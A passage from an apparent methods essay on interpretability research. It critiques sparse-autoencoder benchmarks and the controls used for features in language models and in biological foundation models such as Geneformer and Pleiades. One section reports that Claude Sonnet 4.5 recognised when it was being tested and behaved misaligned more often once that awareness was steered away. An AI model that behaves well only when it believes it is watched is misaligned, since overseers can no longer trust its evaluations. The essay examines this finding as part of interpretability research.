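Only the soft-frozen baseline matches trained autoencoders on these measures, although Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines do. The soft-frozen baseline isn't very random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start, whereas two random directions in a space of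 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

The fully frozen versions are better evidence. On a test that picks the single feature that best detects a concept, such as a text's language, a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary. As in the salmon study, testing many candidates produces matches by chance. At a threshold of 0.001, about 74 of 73,728 irrelevant features would pass. But Gemma was fully trained in all these tests, so they do not show that its activations lack meaningful structure. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also reports that some standard scores get worse as an autoencoder trains.

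Other methods do separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw activations of three language models, without an autoencoder. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 and the random ones between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The gap is large, but the test used only one random copy of each model, so by the formula above the p-value cannot be below 0.5.

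### Why a good fit does not fix the meaning

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as an estimate of an unknown quantity, as in statistics. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations they are willing to consider, and how they measure errors. The best explanation minimises

average over questions of the difference between the network's answer and the explanation's answer

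Researchers would also report their uncertainty and test the explanation against stated alternatives, such as a random network. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the smallest error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore, but often several candidates tie for the smallest error.

Suppose that a layer has two activations, one for how harmful a request is and one for how blunt it is. A harmful but polite request gives (3, 0). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes it as 3 units of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If someone rotates both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the same request becomes 2.12 units of feature 1 and −2.12 units of feature 2:

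2.12 × (0.71, 0.71) − 2.12 × (−0.71, 0.71) = (3, 0)

Both dictionaries rebuild every request exactly, as would a dictionary rotated by any other angle. Feature 1 means "harmful" in the first dictionary and a mixture of "harmful" and "blunt" in the second, but we can't use reconstruction to choose between them, however much data we have.

Sparsity can distinguish the original dictionary from the rotated one. The activity penalty for this request is 3λ with the original dictionary and 4.24λ with the rotated one. Many sparse autoencoders also rule out negative activity. If requests are usually harmful or blunt but rarely both, the original dictionary has the lower loss.

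But the sparsity penalty favours the wrong dictionary if the properties occur together. Suppose that only harmful requests are blunt. A harmful, blunt request gives (3, 3), which has a penalty of 6λ with the original dictionary. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) describes that request with the second feature alone, for a penalty of 4.24λ. The penalty for the polite harmful request is unchanged. This dictionary fits perfectly and has a lower loss, but its "harmful" feature is inactive whenever a harmful request is blunt. An alarm based on that feature would miss those requests.

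Training the autoencoder again from a different random start is a partial check. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) matches features across two runs and counts a pair as shared only if their directions and the weights that activate them both have a similarity above 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Agreement between runs would not establish what a feature means, since every run on the data above could learn the same wrong dictionary.

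More varied data would distinguish the two dictionaries. If someone rewrites a blunt harmful request politely, the activations change by (0, −3). The original dictionary describes that change with one feature, while the misleading one needs two. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts such as the blunt request and its polite version. Under certain assumptions, these autoencoders provably recover the properties that vary between the texts, up to order and scale. But they cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

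Even when a direction has a clear meaning, we need an intervention to show what it does in the network. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examined features that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. Steering with them made one model write in a contemplative voice and another write as "we". The disclaimer label described when the features were active, but not what they caused.

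Interventions can also decide between circuits. In the earlier example, either component A or component B was enough to make a model refuse. If both are active for every harmful request, a circuit with only A, only B, or both will predict every refusal. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that switching on one component at a time distinguishes the three circuits. Switching on A during a harmless request makes the model refuse, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every such test. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to try.

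### Is success on a useful task enough?

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they recommend measuring progress on proxy tasks instead. These are tasks with measurable results, where success should make researchers more confident that they are approaching their real goal. They also recommend trying simple methods, such as prompting and probing, before inventing complicated ones.

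They base part of their argument on their own work with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 working on the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but say they learned far more from proxy tasks. For example, they had expected probes built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved largely false.

Their main example of success is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They learned that the original result was misleading without needing a complete explanation of the model.

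Critics reply that a method can succeed for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares such methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works, which gives no warning of when the fix will fail. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the pragmatic approach but objects that it does not explain how to tell when a proxy task no longer tracks the real goal. Joshi and colleagues cite probes that predict well even though steering along the same direction is unreliable. They want researchers to state the conditions under which a result should carry over.

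In the 8 per cent result, subtracting the direction may have reduced the model's awareness of being tested, or it may have disrupted the model in a way that made bad behaviour more common. Subtracting random directions of the same length would be a weak control. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* found that feature directions damaged performance on unrelated tasks in three models, while random directions that distorted the activations equally did not. A stricter control would subtract directions for unrelated concepts, found by the same method. If only the direction for test awareness raised the rate of bad behaviour, general disruption would be an unlikely explanation.

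This only requires researchers to name and test the rival explanations that would make a method fail where they intend to use it, so pragmatic researchers can meet the requirement. Full understanding is much more demanding, and one critic of the ambitious position considers it unattainable because no person could keep all the details of a large model in mind.

### Untreated wells and untrained networks

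Some of these controls resemble those in a biology laboratory.

| Purpose | In cells | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Remove only the suspected cause | Untreated wells | The same prompt without the property, or the model before a particular stage of training |
| Keep the side effects of the intervention | Solvent without the drug | A direction of the same length for an unrelated concept |
| Break the link with the label | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels |
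| Remove everything the system has learned | No counterpart | An untrained network |
| Measure variation between repeated measurements | The same treatment on several plates | Almost no counterpart, since the same prompt gives the same activations |

An untrained network lacks everything that training would have given it, whereas an untreated cell in a drug experiment is a working cell that lacks only the drug. A dead salmon is also a different kind of control, because it keeps much of the structure of a living one. A biologist cannot build a cell from the same parts with random connections between them, let alone 100 such cells.

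A control with shuffled labels would not have caught the problem with the film reviews. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on both the trained BERT and the random copies, so the original result would have passed. The image controls for batches and backgrounds described earlier are similarly limited, because each rules out only the explanation it was designed to test.

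Researchers can also randomise a network one part at a time, such as a block of layers, to find out which part a result depends on. Or they can apply a random rotation to the activations at one layer. A linear probe can do just as well after the rotation, but a claim about what an individual unit responds to should fail. If the claim still holds, the method would have assigned a meaning to any unit.

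A network retrained from a different random start is the closest thing to a second donor. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared the small language model GPT-2 with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seed. Each model had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. For each model, the researchers tested all 16,384 combinations of its 14 most influential attention heads, the components that move information between words. By the same strict criterion, some of the five models needed two heads for the task and others needed three.

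## Features inside models trained on biological data

Some neural networks learn from measurements of cells. Researchers can test whether a feature inside such a network affects its output by changing the network's activations. To test whether the feature corresponds to a cause in the cell, they have to change a cell.

### Two genes with one regulator

Suppose that a regulator protein switches on genes A and B, and that neither gene affects the other:

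gene A ← regulator → gene B

The regulator is active in half of the cells. Each gene is highly active in 80 per cent of those cells and in 20 per cent of the others. Among cells where gene A is highly active, the share with a highly active gene B is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If a regulator controls both gene A and gene B, a network can predict gene B from gene A even when its data do not include the regulator. When gene A is highly active, a feature in the network switches on and the network gives gene B a 68 per cent chance of being highly active too, compared with 32 per cent in the remaining cells. If a researcher deletes the feature and the prediction falls to the average of 50 per cent, the feature affects the network's output. But if a biologist silences gene A in living cells, gene B stays highly active in half of them, as before.

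A network can also miss a real cause, such as a regulator that is equally active in every cell in the training data.

### Pathways in Geneformer and scGPT

Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on data from about 30 million and 33 million single cells, respectively. The data show how many RNA copies each cell has made from each gene. During training, the models predict some genes, or their activity, from the other genes in the same cell. This rewards them for learning which genes tend to be active together (co-expression), whatever the cause.

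*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, March 2026) examined whether the models had also learned which genes control which. Kendiukhov ran 2,000 cells from the leukaemia cell line K562 through Geneformer and trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of its 18 layers. Each autoencoder had 4,608 features and could use only 32 of them to describe the activations for one gene in one cell.

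To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active. He then tested whether they overlapped more than expected by chance with gene lists from five databases covering pathways, protein interactions and known regulatory relationships. About 52 per cent of Geneformer's features matched at least one list, as did 31 per cent of scGPT's. One feature in Geneformer's first layer, for example, was most active on genes for cell division. Features that tended to be active together formed 141 groups, with themes such as immune signalling, metabolism and DNA replication.

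Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts, but the design of the autoencoders largely determined that number. Their 18 dictionaries contain 4,608 features each, 82,944 in total, and all but 419 were active at least once in a test sample. Nearly half of the active features have no biological label, and the same concept can appear in several layers.

Kendiukhov also deleted 50 well-labelled features from layer 11, one at a time. Predictions changed more for genes that matched the deleted feature's label than for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36. This supports a claim about the model, although the factor is partly a result of the labelling, because each feature is labelled from the genes on which it is most active, and deleting it changes the activations most at those genes. In scGPT, the median factor was 0.98, so deletion had no specific effect.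 However, that test used a placeholder value of 1 for every gene's activity, because Kendiukhov had not kept the real values.

Some features also respond to how a laboratory processed the cells. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found both biological and technical signals in Geneformer, scGPT and scFoundation. Changing the features reduced technical effects in the models' outputs while preserving the main biological signal. This can help correct batch effects, but it is again a result about the models rather than the cells.

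### Silencing 48 transcription factors

To test whether the features reflected gene regulation, Kendiukhov used data from a large experiment by other researchers. They had silenced thousands of genes in K562 cells, one per cell, and measured how the activity of the other genes changed. They silenced each gene with CRISPRi, which blocks the production of its RNA.

Kendiukhov chose 100 of the silenced genes, including 48 for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. The test had three steps:

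1. Run 20 cells with the same silenced gene through Geneformer.
2. Find the features in layer 11 whose activity differs from that in unaltered cells.
3. For a transcription factor, check whether the genes that define those features include more of its known targets than chance would predict.

Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes. But the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2 per cent), below the 30 per cent that Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success.

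K562 cells may be too uniform for an autoencoder to learn features for many transcription factors, so Kendiukhov trained new autoencoders on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from the immune system, kidney and lung. This time 5 of the 48 factors (10.4 per cent) passed, up from three. None of the five was among the original three, which suggests that chance produced many of the successes. If each test had a 5 per cent false-positive rate, about 2.4 of the 48 factors would pass by chance.

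### Could the test have detected regulation?

The new autoencoders rule out only one alternative to Kendiukhov's conclusion that Geneformer itself is the bottleneck. Both versions of the test used the same 20 cells per gene, Geneformer activations and list of known targets. That list, from the database TRRUST, is incomplete, and a transcription factor may control different genes in K562 cells than in other cells. Silencing a gene changed only about 2.5 features on average, which left few genes to compare with the list. The original autoencoder also did not reproduce about 18 per cent of the variance in layer 11, and that variance could contain information about regulation.

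If Geneformer had learned the targets of all 48 factors, but the test had only a 10 per cent chance of detecting this for each one, the test would find 4.8 factors on average, close to the observed results. Kendiukhov reports no positive control that would show the test's real chance of detection. One could apply the same test to the measured gene activity of the 20 cells, without Geneformer. If known targets stood out for only five factors there too, the problem would lie in the data or the list of known targets.

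More successes would not have proved that Geneformer had learned gene regulation either. The input came from cells in which the gene was already silent. If that gene's targets had become less active in those cells, the features for those targets could change simply because the input had changed.

A better test would start with data from an unaltered cell and remove only the transcription factor from the input. Researchers would then compare the model's predictions with what happened in real cells after CRISPRi. They should include pairs like genes A and B, which are active together even though silencing A does not affect B. A model that had learned only co-expression would wrongly predict a change in B.

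Such a test also needs a lower bound. *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026) sets one by training the same kinds of predictor on 768 random numbers for each silenced gene instead of Geneformer's 768. Geneformer's numbers are useful only if they lead to better predictions than the random ones, including on data from other experiments. The study reports that predictions failed to transfer and were entangled with sampling depth.

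Evidence from a different method supports Kendiukhov's negative conclusion. Kendiukhov's *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examined attention, which determines how much the activations for one gene draw on those for another. Attention predicted the effects of silencing genes with an AUC of 0.70, while simple baselines that treated genes individually reached 0.81 to 0.88. Deleting the attention heads that seemed related to regulation did not make the models' predictions worse. The weak CRISPRi result is therefore probably not due to the autoencoders alone. But concluding that the models contain almost no information about regulation would still be too strong, because neither method has been shown to detect such information when it is present.

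### Deleting a feature and silencing a gene

Kendiukhov's *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) looked for causal links between features. It deleted a feature in one layer and recorded which features changed in later layers across 200 cells. It subtracted only the deleted feature's contribution, so errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction did not count as effects. An effect counted as a link only if it was reasonably strong and had the same direction in more than 70 per cent of cells.

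Deleting a DNA repair feature in Geneformer, for example, weakened a later feature for the response to DNA damage. When both features in a link had labels, they shared at least one label about 53 per cent of the time. Kendiukhov had started from the features with the richest labels, and some linked pairs shared more than 100, which makes that figure less impressive. Agreement between Geneformer and scGPT is better evidence of common structure. Links between the same two biological processes appeared in both models 1,142 times, compared with about 107 when the labels were shuffled.

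These links come from real interventions, but the interventions were on the models. CRISPRi changes something else:

| | Deleting a feature in Geneformer | Silencing a gene with CRISPRi |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher changes | One direction in the activations, which may be active for many genes | The production of RNA from one gene |
| What can respond | Later layers and the model's predictions | Other genes, proteins and the cell's growth |
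| When the response appears | Within one calculation | Over hours or days |
| What the result concerns | The model | The cell |

Kendiukhov converted links between features into predictions about genes that could be compared with CRISPRi data, pairing each of the first feature's ten leading genes with each of the second feature's ten. CRISPRi data were available for 282,250 of these pairs. The predicted and measured changes had the same direction in 56.4 per cent of them, and the sizes of the changes were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.038. For 36 of 599 silenced genes, the predicted targets included significantly more responding genes than expected, but about 30 would pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance.

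Even the 56.4 per cent may not be better than chance. Kendiukhov compares it with 50 per cent, which is the right figure only if increases and decreases are equally common in at least one of the two data sets. In the main Geneformer experiment, 80 per cent of the links had the same sign. If 60 per cent of the CRISPRi changes also had that sign, unrelated predictions would agree in

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

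or 56 per cent of cases. Shuffling the predictions among the genes would give the correct baseline.

But this comparison could miss real regulation that the model has learned. One link between features yields up to 100 pairs of genes. If one pair reflected real regulation and the other 99 agreed with CRISPRi half the time, overall agreement would be only 50.5 per cent. The CRISPRi data also include indirect effects, because the cells had time to adjust before measurement.

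Hidden backup routes are a less likely explanation for the weak results. In a follow-up study, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) deleted related features together. Deleting three at once had only about 59 per cent of the summed effect of deleting each alone. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but if the features backed each other up, as in the earlier refusal example, deleting them together would have a larger effect than the sum. Kendiukhov found such an excess in only 0.14 per cent of cases, though the study tested just eight groups of three features.

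The same study traced all 4,065 sufficiently active features in layer 5, not only those with rich labels. Eight of the 20 features with the most links had no biological label, so a search restricted to labelled features would have missed them. The unlabelled share was similar among all the features, at 46 per cent.

Kendiukhov also amplified features that are more active in mature immune cells. Amplifying any of three such features in Geneformer's last layer moved the model's output towards the pattern of mature cells, in every cell tested. The shifts were tiny, at most about 0.0025 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. Kendiukhov describes this as causal evidence for control of cell state, but the experiment changed only the model's output, not the state of any actual cell. A laboratory could test the claim in immature cells by activating the genes whose predicted activity rose most and checking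 whether the cells matured.

### Gene knockouts under the microscope

Researchers can also intervene on cells before they search for features. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues, 2025) studies a model trained to fill in hidden parts of microscope images. Many of the images showed cells in which researchers had knocked out a gene with CRISPR, which cuts the gene's DNA. The model was trained without the names of these genes.

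Donhauser and colleagues learned a dictionary of 8,192 features from the model's activations. They first rescaled the activations using unaltered cells, much as sphering does, so that ordinary variation such as the cell cycle would not dominate the dictionary. Their method then selects the five directions that best match an image's activations, subtracts their contribution, and repeats this 20 times.

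The model's activations contained both biological information and batch effects. A linear probe was 87.8 per cent accurate at identifying which of 272 experiments an image came from. On experiments not used to train it, another probe was 32.1 per cent accurate at identifying which of 39 groups of related genes had a member knocked out, compared with 2.6 per cent by chance. Accuracy on difficult tasks like this one fell when the probe used activations rebuilt from the dictionary, so the features had lost some of the biological information.

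One feature was most active in images of cells in which CRISPR had been used to disable a gene for adherens junctions, the structures that attach neighbouring cells to each other. These cells were typically small, bright and isolated. CRISPR does not succeed in every cell, and some cells in the same images were still large and flat. An expert judged by appearance that 31 of the 124 cells in five images were unaffected. A heat map of the feature was dark over 27 of those 31 cells and bright over all 93 that the expert classified as affected. The map therefore closely matches the expert's classification by appearance. To find out whether it also identifies the cells that kept a working gene, researchers would have to measure the gene or its protein in each cell.

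Knockout labels give stronger evidence of an effect than co-expression would. If researchers had only observed that cells were rounder when their junction genes were less active, the lower gene activity might have caused the rounding, or crowding might have caused both. Here the researchers chose which wells lost the gene. If they placed the knockouts on the plates at random, rule S1 applies, and a feature that depends on the knockout is an effect of it. The result also needs confirmation in new wells, because 8,192 features and 39 gene groups give 319,488 possible pairs, and some will match by chance.

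Even a confirmed effect would not establish that the feature measures the loss of junctions. A knockout could activate it by two routes:

knockout → lost junctions → rounder cells → feature

knockout → fewer cells → more empty background → feature

Unaltered cells are usually more densely packed in the images, and Donhauser and colleagues found that the empty background matched the feature as well as the affected cells did. They regard exposed background as an important characteristic of these knockouts. But any knockout that kills cells or slows their growth would expose more background, even if the junctions stayed intact. The difference between cells within the same image suggests that overall density is not the whole explanation, but local density could still contribute because a small round cell has more empty space around it than a flat one.

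A laboratory could separate the two routes by starting both knockout and unaltered wells with randomly assigned numbers of cells. If the feature responds to density alone, it should also become active in sparse wells of unaltered cells. Selecting wells that end up equally dense would be less reliable, because the knockout may itself affect density, and a knockout well that is as crowded as an unaltered one may be unusual in other ways.

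### Biomarkers from a model's features

A model's features can also suggest what to measure in patients. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) does this with tissue images. Its classifiers were trained on one collection of tumours and tested on another, with an AUC of 0.84 for breast cancer subtypes, 0.80 for microsatellite instability in bowel cancer and 0.97 for two types of lung cancer. These results confirm that the classifiers can predict the categories in new tumours, but confirming a hypothesis about a particular tissue feature would still require someone to measure that feature without knowing the categories.

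Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the interpretability company's work with Prima Mente on Pleiades, a model Prima Mente developed. Pleiades has 7 billion weights and was trained on human DNA and on methylation, a chemical marking that helps control genes. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and a classifier built on Pleiades used these fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease in a group of 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis.

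Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, so the researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades's last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classification. Nine features accounted for most of the classification, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

A later, much simpler classifier used only fragment lengths. Its 11 inputs were chosen from 2,478 candidates (seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome) because they were selected in at least 90 of 100 resampled versions of the training data. On 25 people from a separate study, this classifier had an AUC of 0.78. Fragment length predicts the diagnosis without the other inputs, so it is probably not just a suppressor.

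With only 25 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the length-based classifier's AUC runs from 0.56 to 0.95. A classifier based on methylation had an AUC of 0.55, but its interval, 0.29 to 0.79, overlaps widely with the one for length, so the test does not establish that length is the better predictor. Combining length, methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from gave an AUC of 0.84.

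The combined classifier scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease, which Goodfire interprets as a sign that the classifier is specific to Alzheimer's. The score might instead be low because the Parkinson's samples came from a different source. Testing the classifier on blood from Alzheimer's patients collected and processed the same way as the Parkinson's samples would distinguish the two explanations.

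Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The research report more cautiously calls the work an early proof of concept and says that fragment length may reflect a confounder or the way the samples were collected. The study found an association between fragment length and Alzheimer's disease that helped predict diagnoses in new people. It did not establish that the disease changes fragment length, or test whether fragment length affects the disease.

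The researchers matched patients and controls in the first group by age and sex, and ranked each person's measurements across regions to reduce batch effects. But ranking does not remove a difference in handling that affects some regions more than others. A laboratory could test for this by dividing each blood sample and randomly assigning the parts to different storage times and preparation methods. If handling changed the same 11 measures by as much as they differed between patients and controls, it could explain the original result. Otherwise, the next step would be to follow healthy people for several years, handling everyone's samples identically, and see whether the measures change before or after the first signs of disease.
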